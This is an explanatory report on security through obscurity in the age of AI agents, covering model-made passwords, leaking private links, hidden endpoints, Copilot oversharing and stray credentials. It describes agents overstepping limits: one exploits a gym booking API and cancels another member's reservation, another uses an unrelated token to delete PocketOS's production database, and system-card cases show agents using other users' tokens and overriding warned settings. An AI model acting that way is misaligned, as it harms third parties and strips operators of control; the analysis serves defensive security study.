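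Other experiments found the same weakness in simpler tasks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the model chose 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each number was requested separately, 10 of the models failed the statistical tests on all 15 distributions. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) had models write random 16-character strings, which is closer to writing a password, and every model tested favoured some characters over others.

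Results were better in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where most models chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly. But one model that spread its choices fairly evenly between −10 and 10 when asked in English always chose the same number when asked in Chinese. Even a perfectly random four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which the guesser in the earlier example could try in one second.

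Models produce much better random numbers when they have a program generate them. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers with tools. Code that models write for other people to run also seems to generate random numbers in a mostly sound way. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched 3,032 ChatGPT conversations that contained random-number code and found 17 cases of weak generation, though its automatic rules could detect only known patterns.

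Coding agents can call secure password generators but don't always do so. In Irregular's tests, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 usually called one when asked to "generate" a password, but could make up a password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Many developers never mention passwords, and the agent creates one while working on something else. Irregular found agents writing made-up passwords into the settings files of database servers, where a developer who doesn't review the files would miss them.

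GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, then tried to measure how common this is. It collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and built statistical profiles of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, with only 35% of its passwords unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords shared fragments. GitGuardian compared the profiles with 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified about 28,000 as model-written.

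That is less than 0.1%, and GitGuardian concluded that the problem is not widespread. The count is also uncertain, because a method that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in a thousand would produce 34,000 false matches, more than the total GitGuardian reported. The sample is weak evidence about passwords in private code, where agents may behave differently or write a larger share.

Keeping the production database's password out of an agent's context gives less protection if a model made up that password, because another copy of the same model may generate the same one. Irregular advises security teams to replace any password that a model may have written, and to make agents get new ones from a secure random source.

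## How unguessable links and tokens leak

A private link is useless until the server sends somebody a copy, and every copy works as well as the first. The same is true of a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has it, such as the keys many programs use to log in to online services. Calculations of how hard a link or token is to guess assume that the guesser has never seen it, so they don't apply to someone who reads it in a log file.

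### Where the copies go

Tennison lists ways in which a capability URL can leak.

| Route | Who may see the link |
|---|---|
| Address bar | Anyone looking at the screen, for instance during a presentation |
| Browser history | Services that synchronise histories between devices, and some browser add-ons |
| Server logs | Anyone with access to the logs |
| Searching from the address bar | The search company, if a stray space makes the browser treat the link as a search |
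| Phishing protection | The browser's maker, if the browser sends addresses back for checking |
| Scripts from other companies | Whoever runs a script inside the private page |
| Email | Mail providers, anyone who can read the backups, and anyone the recipient forwards it to |

Links can also leak through the Referer header (misspelled in the standard). When a browser follows a link to another site, or loads an image from one, it can use this header to report the address of the page it came from. A private page that displays an image hosted elsewhere could therefore reveal its own address to the image's host before the reader clicks anything. By default, major browsers now send other sites only the name of the site the request came from, without the rest of the address.

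Search engines can collect addresses from any of these places, so a page that only its link protects can end up in search results.

Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Tragedy of Convenience*, studied links that companies send by text message. They collected 33 million messages from websites that publish texts sent to disposable phone numbers, and extracted about 323,000 different links. When they opened the links at least a year after the messages arrived, 701 links from 177 services still exposed personal information, such as financial details and national identity numbers, to anyone who had the link. Twenty of the services also let a visitor change personal records or get into the account.

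Many of these links were also poorly protected against guessing, since 125 of the services used strings with less than 64 bits of randomness. But the researchers didn't need to guess any links to read the 701 pages, because the links were already public. The study can't show how common the problem is across the web, because it covers only services whose messages reached those websites.

### Expiry, revocation and fragments

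Since it is hard to prevent links from being copied, several of Tennison's remedies make the copies less useful. For example, a password-reset link can stop working after its first use or after 15 minutes. Someone who intercepts the email could still use the link within that time, so Tennison warns that a short lifetime may not be enough to protect a valuable account.

The owner should also be able to revoke a link, which means telling the server to stop accepting it. If twenty people have the same link, revoking it shuts out all twenty. A service can avoid this by giving each person a different link to the same page, so the owner can revoke them individually.

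Revocation helps only if the owner learns about the leak. W3C warned in the first public draft of the guidance that leaks are hard to detect, because a request from a stranger looks the same as one from the intended reader. An unfamiliar network address might be one of the few clues. The final version omits this warning.

Another remedy is to put the secret in the fragment, the part of an address after the "#". The browser leaves the fragment out of both the page request and the Referer header. A script on the page reads the secret and sends it to the server separately. This keeps the secret out of ordinary server logs, but other companies' scripts on the page can still read it, and so can anyone a user forwards the whole link to.

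### The 2014 dispute

The draft led to an argument on W3C's public mailing list in June 2014. Noah Mendelsohn objected that the web wasn't designed to keep addresses secret, and he didn't want W3C to encourage capability URLs.

Meijer (2014) replied that developers could fix the problems, mainly by using URL fragments, whereas the security problems of passwords, cookies and access lists looked "fundamental and unfixable". Meijer therefore thought the guidance should explain how to use capability URLs safely and take no position on whether they should be the default. But Meijer accepted that a system built on sparse capabilities is by nature significantly less secure than an object-capability system.

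Rees (2014) saw no point in debating whether it was ever acceptable to put a secret in a web address, and recalled that a similar argument in 2009 and 2010 had ended in stalemate. "The ship has sailed," Rees wrote, because people were already creating such links and found them easier than accounts and passwords. Rees thought that telling them to stop would have no effect, but that explaining the risks might.

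Tennison's final version is milder than W3C's draft. The draft called the risk of exposure "very high", while the final version says it "can be quite high" unless developers add safeguards. The draft also advised against using capability URLs by default, saying they are secure only in tightly controlled circumstances. The final version drops that advice and recommends fragments, as Meijer had wanted. It still says that addresses were not originally meant to contain secrets, and it adds that capability URLs will not be secure enough for some applications. It also thanks Mendelsohn for suggesting changes.

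Mendelsohn was right about how web software behaves. Putting the secret in a URL's fragment keeps it out of the Referer header and server logs, but doesn't stop people from forwarding the link or posting it in public.

### ChatGPT conversations in Google results

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*, OpenAI's help page used to state that search engines did not index these links, but by 28 April 2025 it stated that users could choose to allow indexing.

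Users made this choice with a checkbox, unticked by default, in the window that displayed the new link. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, reproduces its label, "Make this chat discoverable", and the smaller text below, "Allows it to be shown in web searches".

That summer, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported that a simple Google search brought up nearly 4,500 shared conversations. ChatGPT didn't display users' names, but some people had included identifying details in conversations about addiction, abuse or mental illness. Fast Company warned that its count was probably incomplete. A year later, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) put the number at almost 100,000.

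Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". By early August, the company had removed the checkbox and was working to get the conversations out of search engines. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that had made it too easy to share things by accident.

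Users ticked a box, OpenAI let search engines list the pages, and Google listed them. A longer random string in the links would have made no difference, because the links were published, not guessed.

The checkbox was a discoverability control, a setting that affects whether a resource appears in searches or listings but not who has permission to open it. Anyone with the link could read the conversation, whether or not the user ticked the box. Willison thought the confusion was understandable. To make an informed choice, a user had to know that a link that is impossible to guess still opens for anyone who has it, and that websites can control whether search engines list their pages.

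In July 2026, shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also appeared in Google results, although Claude had no such checkbox. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic told Nolan that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves".

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes how one public post could put a link in Google's results. Each shared chat page carried an instruction not to list it, but Anthropic also told search engines not to fetch these pages, so Google couldn't read that instruction. Google can still list an address it finds on another website without opening the page. The outlet confirmed these settings on 27 July but could not establish whether they were in place when Google first found the links.

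The conversations soon disappeared from the search results, but Nolan found that many of the links still worked. Removing a page from a search engine does not revoke its link, so anyone who had already copied the address could keep using it. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, deleting a link stops future access but leaves any copies that recipients have saved in their own accounts. OpenAI doesn't let users set an expiry date for links.

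### What agents add

A link can leak from more places once an agent has read it. If a colleague pastes a private link to the production database into a support ticket and the agent reads the ticket, the link is in the agent's context. It may also be in the saved transcript, in notes for the next session and in records kept by the company that runs the model. The link stays secret only if all of these stay private. Putting the secret in the URL's fragment (the part after the #) doesn't help here, because the agent has read the whole address.

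Checking the agent's final answers would miss most leaks of this kind. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents sensitive data in simulated tasks, tested five models on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios and left it in logs even more often, while their answers to users contained almost none. The benchmark covers sensitive data in general, but a private link in the agent's context could leak through tools and logs too.

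Secrets can also enter the context by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They found that 520 of the skills leaked credentials or were built to steal them. Of the 1,371 problems that came from vulnerabilities rather than malicious code, 73.5% were scripts that printed a credential. Programmers often print values to check that a script works, and the output normally appears on their own screen. Agent software adds that output to the model's context, where a user can get the credential by asking the model about it.

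One defence is to filter text before the model receives it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a program that runs inside the harness and replaces passwords, keys and other private values with placeholders before they reach the transcript. The placeholders keep the right format so that the agent's commands still work, but that format and the surrounding text can reveal something about the original values.

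Published cases of an agent passing on somebody's existing private link are hard to find. The closest is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026, in which its agents created new links to private material. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that agents sent data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. The agents put these images on image-hosting sites under unlisted links.

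The images came from accounts whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their data. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, Constantin (2026) adds that OpenAI had removed account details beforehand and could not trace the images to users. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The hosting companies helped it take down most of the images, but some were still online at the time of the disclosure.

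OpenAI's access controls protected these images inside its systems. Once the agents had uploaded them, the remaining copies were available to anyone with the links. OpenAI has not reported that any stranger obtained the links. But the incident shows that an agent can copy well-protected data to a place where only a link protects it, even if the agent was never given a link.

### Binding a token to its holder

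Expiry and revocation limit how long a stolen link or token works. A server can make it useless to a thief from the start by also checking who presents it.

A service can limit the harm from a leaked link by also requiring a login. OpenAI does this for conversations shared from a company's ChatGPT workspace. Only eligible members of that workspace can open them, so an outsider who found a link in search results would be refused. But any eligible member could still open the link, and so could an agent working in a member's signed-in browser.

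A more precise method binds a token to a cryptographic key that belongs to one program. The IETF standardised a version of this in 2023, called DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession").

1. The program creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key to itself and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When the program requests a token, it proves that it has the private key. The server links the token to that pair of keys.
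3. With every later request, the program sends the token and a short message signed with the private key. The message includes the time, the address the program is requesting and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The server uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the token belongs to that key.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If an agent copies the token into a public ticket, a stranger who finds it cannot sign the message, so the server refuses the request. An old signed message copied along with the token is of little use, because it is valid only briefly and for one address, and the server can refuse to accept it twice.

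How well binding a token to a private key protects it depends on where the key is kept. If the key is in a file the agent can read, the agent can leak the key and the token together. If the harness keeps the key and signs requests itself, the key never enters the model's context. The agent can still misuse the resource through the harness, because binding only stops other people from using a leaked token.

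Binding also removes the main convenience of a private link, which is that the recipient can open it, or forward it to a colleague, without an account or special software. For pages that must work that way, expiry and revocation are the best protection available.

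## Addresses, functions and files that are merely hard to find

Some unpublished web addresses are hidden endpoints rather than capability URLs. A hidden endpoint is an unadvertised address where a program accepts requests. Developers often create one by leaving an administration page, a test service or an old version of a program online without linking to it. Hiding the address adds a little protection if the program also checks who is making each request. Without that check, people stay out only because they don't know the address.

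### How somebody chose the address

A server may treat a hidden endpoint and a capability URL the same way, answering anyone who presents the right address. But software draws a capability URL at random from a space too large to search, while a developer chooses a hidden endpoint's address so that people can remember it and other programs can use it. The endpoint's address therefore usually describes what it leads to.

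A long address is not necessarily hard to guess. The path `/internal/orders-database/administration-console-v2` has about 50 characters, more than many random links, but someone who knew how the company names things could guess it by combining a few common words.

Suppose 10,000 addresses are plausible. If all were equally likely, a guesser would need about 5,000 tries on average, and neither intelligence nor knowledge of the company would help. But people choose some addresses more often than others. If ten of the candidates equally share 90% of the probability, a guesser who tries those ten first will succeed within six tries more than half the time. Intelligence therefore helps, because a guesser who knows developers' naming habits can order the candidates better. Limiting the rate of requests hardly helps the defender, since six wrong addresses look much like a person mistyping.

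An agent may not need to guess an endpoint's address, because the address, like the production database's, has to appear in the programs that use it. This also makes the address hard to replace after a leak.

### Why robots.txt protects nothing

Some website owners try to hide pages with robots.txt, a text file at a fixed place on a website that lists the parts crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically, mostly for search engines. The IETF's specification of the format, *RFC 9309* (2022), asks crawlers to honour these rules but states that they "are not a form of access authorization". The server doesn't enforce them, so a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the listed pages.

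Listing a private page in robots.txt can make it easier to find, because anyone can read the file. The specification warns that listing a path makes it discoverable. If the owner leaves the page out, a search engine that finds the address elsewhere may fetch the page and show its contents in results. To avoid both outcomes, the owner needs the server to check each request. The specification gives the example of HTTP authentication, in which the server requires credentials before it delivers anything.

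Robots.txt limits an AI agent only if the agent's harness checks the rules before fetching a page. Without that check, an agent that reads the file gains a list of addresses that the owner preferred not to publicize.

### The guess at Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a group of people used a naming pattern to find Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to it on the day it was announced.

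The group knew the format Anthropic had used for its other models and "made an educated guess" about where Mythos was, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by Information Security Buzz. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces some of their knowledge to an earlier leak, in which hackers took information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training startup. A company may guard each address carefully but not think of its naming habits as secret. Outsiders who learn those habits can predict addresses created after the leak.

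The group needed more than the guess to open the model. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes this person as involved "at least in part" in getting the others in, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's environment. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives the same person the leading role, as the one who got in and then let the others in.

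In each version of events, the guess supplied the address and the contractor's access supplied at least some of the authority. The reports don't explain how the two combined. The most likely explanation is a form of ambient authority, in which an account meant for other work could also use Mythos once somebody entered its address. If so, checking whether that account had permission to use Mythos would have blocked the request, even though the guess was correct.

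The group kept using the model and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the group's members were "building simple websites", and one of them claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

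David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Kerckhoffs had made the same argument about codebooks that many officers carried. Mythos had also been poorly hidden before, when Fortune learned that the model existed because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly readable database.

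Humans guessed the location, so the case shows how weak the protection was but not what an AI agent can do. The guess required no special skill, though, and an agent with the same contractor's access and leaked information would have had everything the group had.

### Limits that exist only on the screen

An interface can hide a function just as an unpublished address hides a page. Suppose a gym lets members book classes up to a week ahead. Its booking page runs in the member's browser and sends requests to the gym's server through an API, a set of functions that other programs can call. The page might enforce the limit by showing no button for later classes. If the server accepts a request for any date, only the page enforces the limit. Most members keep to it because they see no other option, but an agent that can write its own requests to the API can book a later class.

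Bird, an Australian software developer, describes such a case in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. By April 2026, Bird had set up an agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.6, to book popular gym classes. While trying to book a class, the agent discovered that the booking company's API accepted reservations months before they were supposed to open. The API also let one member cancel another's reservation. Some of its other functions did check permissions properly, and the agent compared these with the faulty ones when Bird told it to report the problem to the company.

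Bird wrote only that the agent could cancel other people's reservations, but in August ABC News reported that it had done so. According to a summary in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could do anything about it. Without being told to remove anyone, the agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved Bird up to third. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* records that when Bird asked the agent to reverse this, it replied that it couldn't.

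Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. But if the reports are accurate, the agent did not have to get past any check, because the server would have done the same for any member who sent that request.

The evidence for the episode is thin. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice about it a day after the ABC story, but that advice repeated the ABC's account (ASD, 2026). The AI Incident Database cites only that story and Bird's own post, which has reportedly disappeared from the website of Bird's employer.

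The security company Aikido then tested whether an agent would behave this way again. It built an imitation booking site with both faults and connected Claude Opus 4.6 to it through OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Bird had used. Aikido held ten conversations with the agent, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls, and never explicitly told it to exploit a flaw. The agent got around the one-week limit in nine conversations, five times after the user's first message. In two conversations, it cancelled another (made-up) member's reservation.

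Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often this would happen. At the 95% confidence level, two cancellations in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and nine bypasses in ten with a rate from 55% to nearly 100%. Aikido also tested only one version of OpenClaw on one site that it had deliberately made vulnerable. It left Claude's extended reasoning off, and thought that turning it on would probably have led to more refusals.

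Aikido also had an interest in the result. It is a security company, so alarming findings about agents are good for its business, and it had already taken a public position on this software. Months before the test, Durnas had told the company's readers in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous* that the safe choice was not to use OpenClaw. These interests are a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, but the result is at least consistent with Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, which, TechRepublic notes, warned that the model could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking permission.

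In the eight runs without a cancellation, the server would still have accepted one. The other members kept their places only because the agent didn't notice or didn't use the function. A different model or a differently worded request could change that. A check on the server would have protected the reservations in all ten runs.

The missing check makes the booking server a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. The server can cancel any reservation, and it cancelled whichever one was specified in the request. TechRepublic identifies the fault as "broken object level authorization", which is first on OWASP's 2023 list of API risks. OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, recommends that every function that receives a record's identifier check whether the requester is allowed to perform the requested action on that record.

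ASD's recommendations include "appropriate authentication processes" for users of online services. Authentication alone would not have been enough here, because it only establishes who is making a request. In Aikido's version, the server identified the logged-in user but never checked whether that user owned the reservation.

Bird could have reduced the risk on the agent's side by giving it a booking tool that accepted only the name and time of a class within the coming week. The agent couldn't then have cancelled anyone else's booking. But this would have protected the gym's members from only one agent. The gym can't rely on every member to set up such a tool, so the check has to be on its server.

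The fault is an old one, and a curious person or a simple script could have exploited it. Agents mainly make it more likely to be found. Few people would study an API to get into a morning class, but an agent may do so as an ordinary step in the task. ASD warns online services that agents might find and exploit such flaws "at speed and scale".

### Files that Copilot brings to light

In many companies, employees have permission to open files that the owners never meant them to see. They usually don't open these files because they don't know the files exist. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents, emails and chats, can expose such files without breaking any access rule.

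Many of these documents are in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files on internal sites. When an employee asks a question, the software around the model searches the company's content for relevant passages, leaving out any the employee isn't permitted to open. It adds the remaining passages to the model's context, and the model uses them to answer. If this works as designed, Copilot never draws on a file the employee couldn't have opened directly.

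Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, a guide for administrators, describes a fictional company with a budgeting site. The site's owner never set up proper permissions because most people "don't know about this site". When a marketing specialist who happens to have access asks Copilot for budget information, Copilot takes it from that site.

Alex always had permission but lacked the designation, which Copilot supplied. An ordinary search box could have supplied it too, but only if Alex had thought to search for confidential budgets. With Copilot, a harmless question about next year's advertising might bring one up.

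In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Minasyan (2025) attributes most oversharing inside companies to settings rather than bad intentions. An owner may open a site to the whole organisation, or leave the default sharing option on "everyone". Sometimes a file's permissions don't match those of the site that contains it. Minasyan writes that Copilot and other agents amplify these mistakes because they can find and combine information from many places.

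Finding the mistakes in advance is harder for sites that rely on being obscure. One tool Minasyan recommends checks for oversharing every week, but by default it covers only the company's 100 most active sites. A budgeting site that most people have never heard of may well not be among them, so an administrator would have to set up a separate check for it.

### Hiding a file compared with closing it

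Microsoft offers two settings for keeping overshared files out of Copilot's answers while a company fixes its permissions. Both control discoverability, like the checkbox on shared ChatGPT conversations, so neither changes who may open a file.

Restricted SharePoint Search applies to the whole company. Administrators list up to 100 sites whose permissions they have checked, and company-wide search and Copilot then cover only those sites. Users can still find their own files, files that colleagues shared with them directly, and files from sites they often visit. Approving a hub site also lets in all the sites attached to it without counting them towards the 100, so Microsoft advises administrators to check the permissions on those too.

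In the example, the administrator leaves the budgeting site off the list, and Copilot stops using it to answer Alex's questions. Microsoft writes that Alex then "can’t access any other sites" beyond the approved ones and those Alex already uses. That wording is misleading, because the same guide says the setting honours existing permissions. If a colleague sent Alex the budgeting site's address, Alex should still be able to open the site.

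With Restricted Content Discovery, administrators instead choose individual sites to hide. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that the setting does not affect permissions and that "Users with access can still open files" on a hidden site. The setting also has no effect on searches that start within the site. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take over a week to take full effect.

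The setting, as Microsoft originally designed it, also had exceptions for Copilot. Files on a hidden site could still appear in answers if the user owned them or had recently worked with them, and Copilot could summarise a hidden document that the user had open. Minasyan therefore overstated the setting's effect in September 2025 by describing it as a way to block a site from Copilot "regardless of access permissions".

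On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it would remove the exception for recent files by the end of the month. Files on a hidden site would then no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search, even for users who had just viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft also planned to remove the Copilot button and other AI features from hidden sites. The notice included no change to who may open a file directly.

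An administrator can also change the permissions themselves. With Restricted Access Control, the administrator lists the people who may use a site, and SharePoint refuses everyone else, whatever permissions they had before. Alex can't open the budgeting site without being on its list, even with the address. Minasyan presents the feature as a quick way to contain a problem while the company works on a lasting fix.

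| Setting on the budgeting site | Can Alex find it through Copilot? | Can Alex open it from a link? |
|---|---|---|
| No special setting | Yes | Yes |
| Left off the Restricted SharePoint Search list | No, unless Alex already uses the site or a colleague shared its files with Alex | Yes |
| Restricted Content Discovery, after the July 2026 change | No | Yes |
| Restricted Access Control, with Alex not on the list | No | No |

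Whether Restricted Content Discovery can serve as a security boundary depends on which agent the company wants to keep out. Microsoft's software applies the setting before search results reach the model, so Copilot can't get a hidden file out of company-wide search by rewording the query. The setting is an enforced limit for that one route. But another agent might work in Alex's browser or run commands under Alex's account, with all of Alex's permissions. It could open the budgeting site from an address in an old email, then use the site's own search to look through the rest.

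Hiding sites also makes Copilot less useful to the people who should have the information. Microsoft cautions that overusing Restricted Content Discovery can make answers inaccurate or incomplete, because Copilot has less material to work from. It presents both discoverability controls as ways to gain time to review permissions. Once the company corrects the permissions on the budgeting site, it can make the site searchable again, and Copilot will use it to answer the finance team's questions but not Alex's.

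## Credentials the agent was never told about

An undisclosed credential is a password, key or token that an agent can access but was never told about. An administrator can correct the permissions on every site and still leave a working password in a file the agent is allowed to open. Even if the password is as random as a capability URL, the agent can read it, so its only protection is the obscurity of where it is stored.

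### A random string in an ordinary place

A program that runs unattended has to read its password from somewhere, so developers store credentials in settings files or let a command-line tool save one after the first login. A coding agent usually runs with the permissions of the developer's account, so it can read these files too.

By Shannon's measure, hiding a token among files adds little protection. Suppose a token with 128 random bits is in one of 100,000 files. Even if every file were equally likely to hold it, the location would be only about as hard to guess as a 17-bit key. No server counts or slows down wrong attempts, because the agent is reading files on its own machine. The location is also easier to guess than this figure suggests, because developers keep credentials in a few customary places.

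A bearer token also doesn't show the server what its owner meant it for. If somebody creates a token for one small job but the service gives it broad permissions, the server will accept it for anything those permissions allow.

Agents usually find credentials after something blocks their task, as in most of the incidents below. An access-denied error shows the agent that a credential would solve the problem, so an agent that keeps trying has a reason to look for one.

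### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. About a day later, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

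Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also deleted the backups attached to the volume. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

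When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a model's explanation is new text that may not match what produced its earlier output, but it does fit the other facts. If it is accurate, the agent found a token it was never told about but did not know that the volume held live data. PocketOS's failure to mention the token did not protect the database, and the agent's ignorance about the volume contributed to the loss.

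The agent also had written rules against destructive commands that the user had not requested. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane concludes.

### Where the token was and what it could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says PocketOS would never have stored it if anyone had known it could also delete production data. The agent was able to delete the data because it could read the token and because the token could do far more than its job required. Fixing either fault would have prevented this deletion, but the two fixes protect against different things.

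| | Token covers the whole account | Token covers only web domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can read it** | The agent can delete the production volume, as happened | The agent can disrupt the domains but cannot delete the volume |
| **Agent cannot read it** | The agent cannot use it, but anyone else who obtains a copy can delete data | The agent cannot use it, and a leak endangers only the domains |

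Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Railway's own account, published after it had recovered the data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one project or one environment within it. It also describes a separate scheme in which users grant specific permissions to outside applications. PocketOS's token was the widest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

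Crane and Railway can both be partly right. If Railway's list is accurate, Crane was wrong that nobody could restrict a token to one environment. But the workspace and project tokens are limited by which part of the account they cover, and Railway does not describe a token that can only change domains. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a project token for managing them would probably have covered the production volume too. Using that token might then have protected PocketOS's other projects but not its database.

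Abdelwahab also mentions a third fault, that the deletion took effect immediately. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API had no such delay. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. The delay gives the owner time to notice a deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a token it finds.

The backups had survived, despite Crane's fears. Railway, which hosted PocketOS, keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure. The token could not destroy those copies, so PocketOS got its data back. Abdelwahab explains that the old API route had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery, and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

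Railway now recommends that agents connect through its own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored in a file on the user's disk. This addresses both where the credentials are stored and what they can access. An agent can still delete the wrong volume if one of the server's tools can delete volumes, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The new connection method also doesn't disable old tokens that are still in files, so somebody has to find and revoke them.

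*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collected comments from several security companies, which drew different lessons. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, called the deletion "an access control failure" and recommended identity security platforms. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells threat detection, did not think access control had broken down and called for systems that intervene in real time. Both recommended roughly what their companies sell. Carignan is right that Railway's check worked as designed, since the token was valid and covered the volume. But PocketOS had left a token with administrator powers where the agent could read it, which supports Guccione's diagnosis. A monitoring system would also have had only nine seconds to act.

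### Another user's GitHub token

Anthropic had described similar behaviour in the same model two months before the PocketOS deletion, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published in February. During the later stages of training, Anthropic's staff had tried several versions of the model in their own work and sent in hundreds of observations, two of which concerned credentials.

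In the first case, a user asked the agent to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to change a project's code. The agent wasn't logged in. It could have asked the user to log in, but instead it searched an internal system and found a personal access token that somebody had misplaced there. According to Anthropic, the agent was aware that the token belonged to a different user and used it anyway.

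GitHub treats anyone who presents a token like this as its owner, so a change made with it can appear under the name of someone who had nothing to do with it. Anyone who later investigated the change would start by suspecting the wrong person. PocketOS's agent at least used a token that belonged to the company it was working for.

In the second case, the agent needed information from Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for searching it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on, and used the token to post a question to a bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name.

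The second case is less clear-cut. Anthropic notes that the agent was intentionally given broad permissions on that computer, and the user could presumably have asked the bot the same question. But permission to work on a computer doesn't obviously include permission to speak as its owner. Anthropic listed both cases as examples of the model acting "irresponsibly". They also show why an operator can't rely on withholding a tool to keep an agent out of a service when a credential for that service is within the agent's reach.

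Warning labels did not reliably help either. In another incident, the agent switched on a setting so that it could use an internal tool in an unsupported way, even though the setting's name included a warning that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. Such a name may deter an employee who fears for their job, but it does not technically prevent anyone from using the setting.

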